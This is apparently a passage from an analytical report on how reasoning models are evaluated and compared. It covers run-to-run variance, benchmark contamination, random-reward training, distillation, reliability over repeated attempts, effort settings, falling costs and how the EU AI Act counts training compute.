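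Real models vary about as much as this calculation suggests. Hochlehnert and colleagues tested nine models with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters 20 times each, changing only the random seed, the number that starts the random choice of tokens. Scores on the 2024 AIME varied by up to 15 points. Changing the temperature, which controls how random the choice is, shifted the average score by up to 15 points, and running the same test on different computers shifted it by up to 8 points.

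*A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* recommends at least ten runs on small tests. It applied this rule to models that other groups had made by further training DeepSeek's 1.5-billion-parameter student with reinforcement learning. Most showed no significant improvement over the student. The clearest exception was DeepScaleR, which scored 37.0% on the 2024 AIME, compared with the student's 28.7%.

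Setting the temperature to zero, so that the model always takes its most probable token, doesn't make results fully repeatable. Different software adds the same numbers in a different order, and the resulting rounding differences can change which token the model picks when two are almost equally probable. Verma swapped one component of the software that runs Qwen3-8B and got different text on 55% of 256 problems, compared with under 1% when rerunning the same software. Accuracy changed much less, from 90.2% to 92.6%, a difference of six problems.

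Hariri and colleagues report a more reassuring result about rankings, based on running 20 model configurations 80 times each on 120 contest problems. A ranking based on one attempt per problem had an average correlation of 0.967 with the ranking based on all 80, and eight attempts raised it to 0.992. Ranking was easier here because the problem set was four times as large as one AIME and the models differed widely in ability. Models within a few points of each other are much harder to rank. The correlation also doesn't measure how much rankings would change with different problems, because every ranking used the same 120.

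### Test questions in the training data

Developers collect training text from the web, where many benchmark questions appear with their solutions. A model that has seen a question can answer from memory, a problem called contamination. Wu and colleagues tested for it by showing models the first 60% of each question and checking how often they reproduced the rest word for word.

| Test | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
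|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 3.8% |
| AMC | 42.2% | 0% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 | 0% | 0% |

The Qwen model also gave the correct answer to 53.6% of the MATH-500 questions when it had seen only the first 60% of each. Its recall disappeared on the two newest tests, so skill at guessing how mathematics questions continue can't explain the MATH-500 result. These results show that the model had already seen many of the older questions, but not how many it would have failed otherwise.

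Contamination may explain a 2025 result in which reinforcement learning with random rewards improved a model's math score. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on faulty rewards, reports that random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo models gained little or got worse, and most of Qwen's gain disappeared on the 2025 AIME.

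Wu and colleagues trace the effect to GRPO's limit on each update. With a typical setting, training stops rewarding a token once its probability reaches 1.2 times the old value, and random rewards then tend to push it back down. A token that starts at a probability of 0.85 can never reach that limit, because 1.2 × 0.85 is more than 1, so only the upward corrections remain. Random rewards therefore strengthen outputs to which the model already gives a high probability, such as memorised answers.

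To test this, they generated arithmetic problems that no model could have seen. Correct rewards steadily improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B on these problems, but random rewards gave no reliable gain. The comparison is imperfect because the new problems also used a different reward, which gave partial credit for close answers.

Other researchers dispute that memory is the main cause. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that its training questions did not overlap with the data behind Qwen2.5-Math, since they come from none of the sources that the model's developers list. That is weaker evidence than a recall test, and it concerns the training questions, not the benchmark. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) offers a better objection, based on training models with random rewards on strings of random tokens. In OLMo-2, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, final accuracy differed sharply depending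 on whether an instruction to solve a mathematics problem came before the string. Random strings have no memorised answer, so random rewards must also be able to strengthen general habits that the prompt brings out.

*Checking the Checkers* treats the question as open. Either way, a Qwen2.5 model's gain on MATH-500 is poor evidence that a training method teaches reasoning. Memorised questions distort comparisons between methods less when both start from the same base model, as in DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter experiment, because they can raise both scores.

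### How a teacher passes on test material

A student model can pick up contamination from its teacher even if the student's developer has never handled the test. This happens most directly when the student trains on traces in which the teacher solves the test questions or close paraphrases of them. Developers usually check for contamination by searching for matching text, which misses paraphrases.

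Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*, looked for a less visible way that a teacher's training on a benchmark could affect its student. They fine-tuned teachers on benchmark questions, then trained students on text that those teachers had generated but that was unrelated to the benchmark. Some students learned from answers to general requests and others from sequences of numbers. For the smallest student, Qwen3-0.6B, they also used a teacher that had not been fine-tuned on the benchmark.

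| Test and training text | Student before | Clean teacher | Teacher fine-tuned on benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond, numbers | 26.3% | 28.3% | 29.8% |
| GPQA Diamond, general answers | 26.3% | 26.3% | 31.3% |
| ARC-Challenge, numbers | 50.0% | 47.4% | 56.3% |
| ARC-Challenge, general answers | 50.0% | 49.2% | 57.3% |

The larger effect, on the science questions of ARC-Challenge, comes from general skill at the task rather than contamination, because that teacher had studied only the benchmark's training questions. The GPQA teacher had studied a set that includes the test questions, but GPQA Diamond has only 198 questions, so the differences are small in absolute terms. Its student answered three more questions correctly than the clean teacher's student after training on number sequences, and ten more after training on general answers. All the scores are close to the 25% expected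 from guessing. Across four students, training on general answers raised GPQA scores by an average of 4.8 points, which makes chance a less likely explanation, although three of the four had no clean-teacher control.

Students that learned from the teacher's probabilities instead of its text showed similar gains. On-policy distillation also uses those probabilities, so it may carry the same risk. A developer who uses someone else's model as a teacher can't rule out contamination by searching the student's training data, because that data may contain nothing that resembles the test.

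### New and reworded questions

If distilled models mostly copied memorised solutions, their scores should fall more than other models' scores on new questions. Hochlehnert and colleagues compared results on the 2024 and 2025 AIME contests; the 2025 contest was harder for almost every model. The table gives each model's gain over the model it was trained from, calculated from the paper's scores.

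| Model | Training | Starting model | Gain, AIME 2024 | Gain, AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIMR | Reinforcement learning | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | +10.0 | −0.9 |
| Oat-Zero | Reinforcement learning | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | +7.3 | +0.1 |
| SimpleRL-Zoo | Reinforcement learning | Qwen2.5-7B | +10.7 | +4.3 |
| Open Reasoner Zero | Reinforcement learning | Qwen2.5-7B | +16.4 | +15.7 |
| DeepScaleR | Reinforcement learning | DeepSeek's 1.5B student | +8.3 | +8.0 |
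| OpenThinker | Distillation | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | +18.2 | +18.7 |
| OpenThinker2 | Distillation | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | +40.7 | +33.7 |

Whether a model's gains carry over to new questions may depend as much on the starting model as on the training method. Hochlehnert and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning is prone to overfitting, meaning gains that don't carry over, and that distillation generalises better. The distilled models did keep most of their gains, but so did two of the five models trained with reinforcement learning. The two that lost all their gains both started from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which could complete a fifth of the 2024 questions from memory.

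Distilled models can overfit too. OpenThinker2 beat OpenThinker by 22.5 points on the 2024 AIME and 15 points on the 2025 one, but scored lower on MATH-500 (81.6% against 88.3%) and on a set of olympiad problems (46.9% against 55.6%). Its developers had not reported results for the last two tests, and Hochlehnert and colleagues suspect that the developers chose training data to suit the tests they did report. Wang and colleagues' distilled models also got worse on contests harder than their training problems, though by less than models trained with reinforcement learning alone.

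Rewording questions is a separate test, because a model can know a question's exact text and still fail when the wording changes slightly. The best recent evidence covers mostly closed models, whose developers don't disclose how much they rely on distillation, so it can't show whether distilled models are more sensitive to wording.

### One correct answer or sixteen

In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google (2026) measured the effects of both rewording and repeating questions. Their benchmark has 136 families of four questions, each with an original and three close variants. The questions are easy for people, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The researchers gave 18 models six attempts at each question, without tools.

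Their strictest measure is the chance that 16 attempts, four at each question in a family, are all correct. If a model gets c_j of its six attempts right on question j, the family's score is the product over the four questions of

C(c_j, 4) / C(6, 4)

A family scores 1 if all 24 attempts succeed. One failure lowers the score to 5/15, or 33%, and a second failure on the same question lowers it to 1/15, or 7%.

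| Model | One attempt, low effort | All 16, low effort | One attempt, highest effort tested | All 16, highest effort tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 94.9% | 74.3% | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.9% | 86.8% | 96.8% | 85.8% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 90.9% | 63.1% | 95.6% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 91.0% | 65.5% | 93.4% | 73.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 79.3% | 35.3% | 91.7% | 67.6% |

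At the highest effort, all five models were almost certain to get at least one of the 16 attempts right. The models' ranking can also depend on the measure. GPT-6.2 Astra at low effort is only two points behind Gemini 4 Neon on one attempt, but more than 12 points behind on all 16.

Some drop is inevitable when all 16 attempts have to succeed. If failures were spread evenly, a model with 96.8% accuracy would get all 16 right 59% of the time. Gemini 4 Neon scored 85.8% because its failures were concentrated on a few questions. On average across the models, about half the shortfall came from questions that a model failed on all six attempts, and half from questions it sometimes got right. Repeating a question would reveal unstable answers but not consistent mistakes.

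In most families of four questions that a leading model failed, it had trouble with only one question, and failing that one only weakly predicted failing the other three. Originals and variants were about equally hard. Because the originals were also new, memorised wording can't explain the uneven results, and small changes in content seem to be enough to make a model fail.

Extra reasoning improved models' reliability much more on text than on images. Raising reasoning effort from low to high increased Gemini 4 Carbon's chance of getting all 16 right from 55.1% to 97.5% on mathematical and rule-following questions, and from 66.8% to 69.9% on visual ones. About 73% of all wrong answers came from misreading an image.

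Output limits matter more under this measure too. Claude Haiku 5.5 hit its limit on 2% of attempts, but those attempts affected 15% of the families.

Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model had failed during development, so the scores don't estimate how often models fail at everyday tasks. There is also no human score for 16 correct answers in a row, because people attempted only the original questions, once each. They got 91% right.

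The 20 configurations that Hariri and colleagues tested on contest mathematics had a median accuracy of 56.5% on one attempt. The median share of problems solved at least once in 80 attempts was 82.1%, and the median share solved all 80 times was 15.0%. A report that gives only single-attempt accuracy leaves out how consistently a model solves the same problem.

### What a report has to state

Hariri and colleagues distinguish two goals. Exact replay means getting the same text again, which requires the same random numbers, software versions, number formats and grouping of requests, and usually the same hardware. Distributional reproducibility means that an independent rerun gives a statistically compatible score. Most readers need only the latter, but it still requires a full account of the test:

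- the exact version of the model, its effort setting and any tools it could use
- the full prompt, including the chat template and any worked examples in order
- the output limit and the share of attempts that reached it
- the temperature and other sampling settings, and the software that ran the model
- the number of questions and of attempts at each, and how the evaluator combined them into one score
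- the extractor or grader, and how it treated refusals and missing answers
- an error estimate that says whether it covers new attempts, new questions or both
- the dates of the questions, and any check for contamination in the model or a known teacher

Publishing the raw outputs is even more useful, because researchers can then run a second extractor on the same text. This let Lyu separate format from ability without retraining a model.

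A closed model can become unavailable even when a paper fully reports its test setup. Kelly and colleagues used Gemini 3.5 Flash to develop their questions but had to leave it out of the results because, by the time they ran the final tests, Google had withdrawn it and was redirecting requests for it to Gemini 3.6 Flash.

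## What deployed models show about cost and the spread of capabilities

Released models show what users pay for a given score and how soon a cheaper model matches it. They are weaker evidence of why the cost falls, because developers change training, hardware and prices between releases and disclose little about these changes. Distillation also matters for regulation, because the European Union uses training compute to decide which models need the closest attention, and distillation can produce a capable model with little training compute of its own.

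### What an effort setting changes

An effort setting lets the user make a model reason for longer or shorter without changing its parameters. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes how one works in an open-weight model that has 552 billion parameters and uses 16 billion of them for each token it writes. A line at the start of the prompt gives the requested effort as a number from 1 to 100, and DeepSeek trained the model with a length penalty that weakens as the number rises. The company's public service offers low, high and max settings, which correspond to 50, 75 and 100. These settings change how much the model tends to write, but they don't cut it off as a token budget would.

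| Test | Effort 25 | Effort 100 | Output tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of eight reasoning tests | 67.1% | 76.3% | About 2.5 times as many |
| MathArena Apex 2025 (very hard mathematics) | 25.3% | 65.6% | 29,100 → 86,100 |
| GPQA Diamond | 89.6% | 90.9% | At least twice as many |
| DeepSWE v1.1 (software engineering) | 66.0% | 74.2% | About 2.5 times as many |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command-line jobs) | 82.4% | 90.6% | About 2.5 times as many |

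More than half of the 9.2-point gain in the eight-test average comes from Apex alone, so the average is a poor guide to what a user would gain on an ordinary question.

If the price per token is the same at every effort setting, output cost is proportional to the number of tokens. On Apex, the model solved 2.6 times as many problems at effort 100 as at effort 25, while tokens per correct answer rose 14%, from about 115,000 to 131,000. On GPQA Diamond, tokens per correct answer roughly doubled or more, and the score rose by 1.3 points.

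DeepSeek reports that effort settings of 60 to 80 achieve most of the accuracy of the maximum setting, 100, with less than half the tokens. The last step to 100 makes agents' runs 1.6 to 1.8 times as long and improves their scores only slightly.

The program that runs the agent can affect the score as much as the effort setting does. At maximum effort, the model scored between 65.5% and 74.2% on DeepSWE across eight program configurations. With the best configuration, it scored 66.0% at a low effort setting of 25, about the same as with the weakest configuration at maximum effort. Higher effort always lengthened the runs, but in most combinations of program and test, accuracy levelled off or dipped at some intermediate settings.

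Setting names mean different things at different companies. According to Raschka, the Ultra setting of GPT-5.6 Sol uses about as much effort as Max but splits the work among four subagents. DeepSeek also tried teams of agents, on a benchmark in which models rebuild programs from scratch. With eight hours per attempt, teams met the target on 30.0% of attempts, compared with 20.4% for single agents. DeepSeek gave both the same amount of time but didn't equalize their token use, so the teams may have cost several times as much.

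The clearest benefit of higher reasoning effort in the newest closed models may be greater reliability. In tests by Kelly and colleagues, higher effort raised GPT-6.2 Astra's chance of getting all 16 attempts right much more than its accuracy on a single attempt.

### Two models at equal score, cost and tokens

Which of two models is more efficient depends on what the comparison holds equal. In *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026), Artificial Analysis, a company that independently tests AI models, compares GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol on two indexes that each combine several tests. Astra cost $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, 2.5 times Sol's $4 and $20. For the same mix of input and output, Astra is therefore cheaper only if it uses less than 40% as many tokens as Sol.

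| Index | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol | Astra's tokens | Astra's cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding Agent Index | 67 | 65 | One-third as many | About the same |
| Intelligence Index | 61 | 61 | Fewer | Higher |

On the coding index the two models cost about the same, and Astra leads by two points. Its lead would probably be larger if Sol were limited to the same number of tokens, a third of what it used. On the Intelligence Index their scores are equal. Astra uses fewer tokens, which matters to a researcher comparing how concisely the models reason, but Sol costs less, which makes it the better choice for a user paying for that mix of tasks.

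The choice of tests can also change the ranking. On 4 September 2026, the day after publishing that comparison, Artificial Analysis (2026) revised the Intelligence Index. It removed GPQA Diamond, on which leading models now score too high to be told apart, and added long office projects and questions about lengthy PDF documents. In the company's figures from later that month, Astra led Sol by about six points. Astra's cost per task was $1.67 on the old index, according to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra (max)*, and $3.26 on the new one. Scores and costs from the two versions of the index are not comparable.

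### How fast the price of a score falls

A fairer measure of price trends is the cost of the cheapest model at a given score on a fixed index. The next table uses figures from Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6.1 Sol replaces GPT-6 Sol* (2026), with every model at maximum effort.

| Model | Price per million tokens (input/output) | Score relative to GPT-6 Astra | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $10/$50 | – | $3.26 |
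| GPT-5.6 Sol | $4/$20 | −6 | $1.99 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $2/$10 | −5 | $1.05 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | $2/$10 | −1 | $0.72 |

By 29 September, less than four weeks after the company first published results for Astra, a model that scored one point lower cost 78% less per task. On 17 November, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported that GPT-6.2 Sol had matched Astra's score at about 15% of its cost.

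Costs can't be expected to keep falling by 85% every 11 weeks, which would amount to a roughly ten-thousandfold drop over a year. The rate is so high partly because the starting point, Astra, was expensive. GPT-6 Sol, which is slightly better than GPT-5.6 Sol, cut the cost of reaching that model's score by 47%, from $1.99 to $1.05. Both calculations are correct, but they describe different levels of capability. They also cover only one company's models over a few months, which is too little to establish a long-term trend.

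### What lies behind a price fall

A task can get cheaper because the model uses fewer tokens or because the company charges less for them. OpenAI halved its token prices between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Sol. That alone would have lowered the cost per task from $1.99 to about $1.00, but the actual cost was $1.05. The whole fall therefore came from the price cut. At constant prices, the tokens GPT-6 Sol used per task would have cost about 5% more than those GPT-5.6 Sol used.

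GPT-6.1 Sol cost 31% less per task than GPT-6 Sol, even though its basic prices were the same and it wrote 10% to 30% more output tokens. The saving must therefore have come from the input. OpenAI had raised the discount for rereading stored text from 90% to 95%, which halved the price of rereading. That could explain the whole saving only if rereading made up more than 60% of GPT-6 Sol's cost. Otherwise, GPT-6.1 Sol must also have read fewer tokens.

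None of this shows why OpenAI could charge less. It may have used better chips or more efficient software, trained a smaller model to the same standard, or accepted a lower profit. Distillation plausibly contributed, since Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) notes that leading developers routinely distil their own models into smaller, cheaper versions. But we can't tell from the price of GPT-6.2 Sol whether OpenAI distilled it from Astra or improved its pre-training. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* says that both models get better results with fewer output tokens, which narrows down what changed but not how OpenAI achieved it.

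Open-weight developers disclose more, but their releases also combine many changes. DeepSeek redesigned V4.1-Flash so that reading a prompt takes nearly half as much computation. Before any reinforcement learning or distillation, its base model roughly matched that of the much larger V4-Pro. DeepSeek then applied reinforcement learning on a large new collection of automatically built tasks, followed by on-policy distillation from more than 40 teachers. It credits essentially all the gains from this later training to better tasks and data, because the algorithms hardly changed. Even if that is right, it doesn't show how much distillation contributed, since DeepSeek had already used distillation for V4. Measuring that would require training a second model the same way but without distillation.

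### How soon open-weight models catch up

OpenAI released GPT-5.6 in July 2026, and DeepSeek deployed V4.1-Flash in September. DeepSeek's own comparison, with each model at its maximum setting, shows how far its open-weight model had caught up with GPT-5.6.

| Test | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 82.7% | 90.6% | 88.8% | 89.1% |
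| DeepSWE v1.1 | 54.4% | 74.2% | 73.0% | 74.0% |
| GPQA Diamond | 89.9% | 90.9% | 94.1% | 93.4% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (harder, partly scientific jobs) | 7.0% | 31.2% | 39.9% | 51.8% |
| CyberGym (security flaws in software) | 76.7% | 88.1% | 84.5% | – |
| ExploitGym (turning flaws into working attacks) | 1.8% | 15.3% | 33.7% | 22.1% |

The open-weight model took about two months to match GPT-5.6 Sol on Terminal-Bench 2.1 and DeepSWE, but had not matched it on Terminal-Bench 4.0 or ExploitGym. Catching up looks quick on a test where every model scores near 90%, because the leader has little room to pull ahead. DeepSeek itself warns that similar benchmark scores don't mean the model equals the leading closed models on the hardest problems.

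The narrow leads also depend on the agent program used. V4.1-Flash scored 90.6% on Terminal-Bench 2.1 in DeepSeek's own program but 84.1% in OpenAI's Codex, a score that would put it behind both closed models. The gap on ExploitGym is too wide for a change of program to explain easily.

A freely downloadable model scored higher than GPT-5.6 Sol on CyberGym but succeeded less than half as often on ExploitGym, so the choice of security test could change the conclusion of a risk assessment. But the model's ExploitGym score was more than eight times that of V4-Flash, so its gap with GPT-5.6 Sol may soon close.

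### Exact traces and summaries

How quickly abilities spread also depends on what a teacher model's developer lets others see. Many companies show users a summary of a model's reasoning and keep the exact trace private. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* presented withholding traces as both a safety measure and a way to protect its models. According to O’Shei’s (2026) summary in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, OpenAI trained student models on programming and defensive security work, giving some exact traces and others high-level summaries. The students given exact traces did better after fine-tuning and a small amount of reinforcement learning.

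The direction of OpenAI's difference fits Griot and colleagues' experiment with compressed traces. The size of the difference matters more for policy, but O'Shei's account doesn't give it. Student models in Griot and colleagues' experiment kept up to 96% of the accuracy, so withholding the exact text may slow the transfer of an ability without preventing it. Summaries are also shorter, so a student model sees less text in each pass over the data, and part of OpenAI's difference could come from the amount of training rather than the missing detail.

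A company that keeps its models' reasoning traces private limits distillation only from those models. Anyone can download an open-weight reasoning model and generate traces from it, so other developers can use a teacher at least as strong as the best open-weight model.

### How the EU's threshold counts distillation

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". According to the law firm Freshfields, the Act presumes that a model belongs in this class if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The provider must then notify the European Commission, in some cases before training has finished.

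Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), providers should generally count all computation that contributes to a model's capabilities, but the guidelines' list of examples includes several exceptions.

| Computation | Does it count? |
|---|---|
| Pre-training and fine-tuning | Yes |
| Reinforcement learning, including the model's attempts | Yes, under the general rule |
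| Training a separate reward model | No |
| Generating private training text, including text the developer discards | Yes |
| Generating training text that is publicly accessible | No |
| Training the teacher used in distillation | No |
| Training models whose parameters the developer merges | Yes |

The table's entry for reinforcement learning is an interpretation, because the list of examples doesn't name it. But a model's attempts at training questions are private text generated for training, and the resulting updates change its parameters directly. The teacher's scoring in on-policy distillation probably counts for the same reason.

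Counting reinforcement learning may make little difference. DeepSeek spent 147,000 GPU hours on R1-Zero and R1. One of the Commission's worked examples assumes a chip that can perform 989 trillion operations a second and runs at half that speed on average. At that rate, DeepSeek's training would come to

147,000 × 3,600 × 989 × 10^12 × 0.5 ≈ 2.6 × 10^23 operations

or less than 3% of the threshold. The training that turned a base model into a leading reasoning model would hardly have registered. Newer models go through far more reinforcement learning, so its share has probably grown.

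The exception for teachers matters more. For pre-training, the guidelines give the approximation

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

where models that use only some of their parameters for each token count only those. Generating text takes about a third as much computation per token as training on it. The example below is invented. A teacher uses 100 billion parameters for each token and trained on 50 trillion tokens, and its student uses 10 billion and trained on 30 trillion. The teacher writes a million solutions of 10,000 tokens each, and the student trains on them twice.

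| Computation | Operations | Counts for the student? |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training the teacher | 3.0 × 10^25 | No |
| Pre-training the student | 1.8 × 10^24 | Yes |
| Writing the solutions | 2.0 × 10^21 | Yes, if they are private |
| Training the student on them | 1.2 × 10^21 | Yes |
| Student's total | 1.8 × 10^24 | |

The teacher's training compute is three times the 10^25 FLOP threshold, and the student's is 18% of it. Distillation adds less than 0.2% to the student's total, regardless of how much it improves the student's ability. To bring the student up to the threshold, the teacher would have to write more than 30 trillion tokens of solutions and the student would have to train on all of them. A developer who buys solutions from a closed model would also need to know the teacher's size to calculate the compute used to write them.

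The rules also treat two ways of combining specialist models differently. Suppose a developer trains ten copies of a model by reinforcement learning, each in a different subject. All ten training runs count if the developer averages the copies' parameters, but none of them has to count if the developer distils the copies into one student. Ma and colleagues found that distillation was one of the best ways to merge skills, so developers have a technical reason to choose it regardless of the law. For V4.1-Flash, DeepSeek merged the parameters of several versions between rounds of reinforcement learning and later distilled from the 40 or more teachers.

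V4.1-Flash may fall below the threshold of 10^25 operations. It trained on 45 trillion tokens and uses 16 billion parameters per token, which gives about 4.3 × 10^24 operations for pre-training. To reach the threshold, DeepSeek would have to have used another 5.7 × 10^24 on later training and private synthetic text, more than on all of pre-training. That is possible, given how much reinforcement learning the company describes. The comparison shows that a model can equal leading closed models on some agentic tests with less than half of 10^25 operations in pre-training. It can't prove that a model under the threshold has matched one above it, because OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish the compute used for GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.

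A small student can therefore fall under the threshold while matching a larger model on particular tasks. It is less clear whether it can match the larger model in general. The performance lost in distillation varies widely between tasks, as it did for MiMo-V2-Flash, although *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes distillation as transferring capabilities with "minimal performance loss".

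### Compute as a first filter

The case for a compute threshold is that a developer can estimate training compute before a model exists, which gives a regulator time to prepare. Nobody has to agree on a prompt, a token budget or an effort setting either. PPC Land, a marketing news site, quotes the Commission's reason for using compute in a related threshold, that it combines model size and training data in a number "reasonably straightforward for providers to estimate". Staff time is also limited. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, puts the Commission's evaluation unit at 36 people, far too few to test every new model thoroughly.

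The guidelines allow an error of 30% in the estimate, so a provider who reports 9 × 10^24 operations may have used 11.7 × 10^24. The figure is also difficult to check. The *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, from the EU's Joint Research Centre, discusses the problem of verifying both declared and undeclared training runs.

Training compute also excludes the compute a model may use for each answer. V4.1-Flash solves 25% of Apex problems at effort 25 and 66% at effort 100, though its training compute is the same at both settings. A larger token budget, a better agent program or a team of agents can also improve results without adding to training compute.

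Testing a model directly avoids these problems, because it measures what the model can do regardless of how the developer trained it. Under the AI Act provision quoted by the law firm DAC Beachcroft, a model can belong to the systemic-risk class because of its evaluated capabilities, or because the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. Training with fewer than 10^25 operations therefore doesn't exempt a model. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has also been able to evaluate models itself and restrict their access to the market (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). According to Freshfields, the Commission can also change the threshold or supplement it with benchmarks.

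Tests can also miss dangerous abilities. AISI's cybersecurity results show how much a small token budget can understate a model's abilities, and a model with open weights that scores low may score higher once other people train it further. Running the tests needn't be expensive, since AISI paid about $10 on average for an attempt of 50 million tokens. Building realistic tasks and checking the results takes much more of a small team's time than running the tests.

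The strongest argument for using both compute thresholds and capability tests is that they tend to miss different models. A threshold misses models that became capable with little compute, and a test misses abilities that its setup fails to bring out. High compute is a good reason to test a model early, but low compute is poor evidence that a model is safe, especially if its developer distilled it from a stronger model.

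Regulators could close part of the gap by adding the teacher's training compute to the student's. But a student with 1.5 billion parameters would then fall into the systemic-risk class whenever its teacher did, even if it could do very little. Many small models trained on public collections of traces might fall into it too. A narrower rule would count only the student's own compute, but treat distillation from a teacher above the threshold as a reason to test the student. Developers would then have to disclose their teachers, including those whose solutions they took from public datasets.
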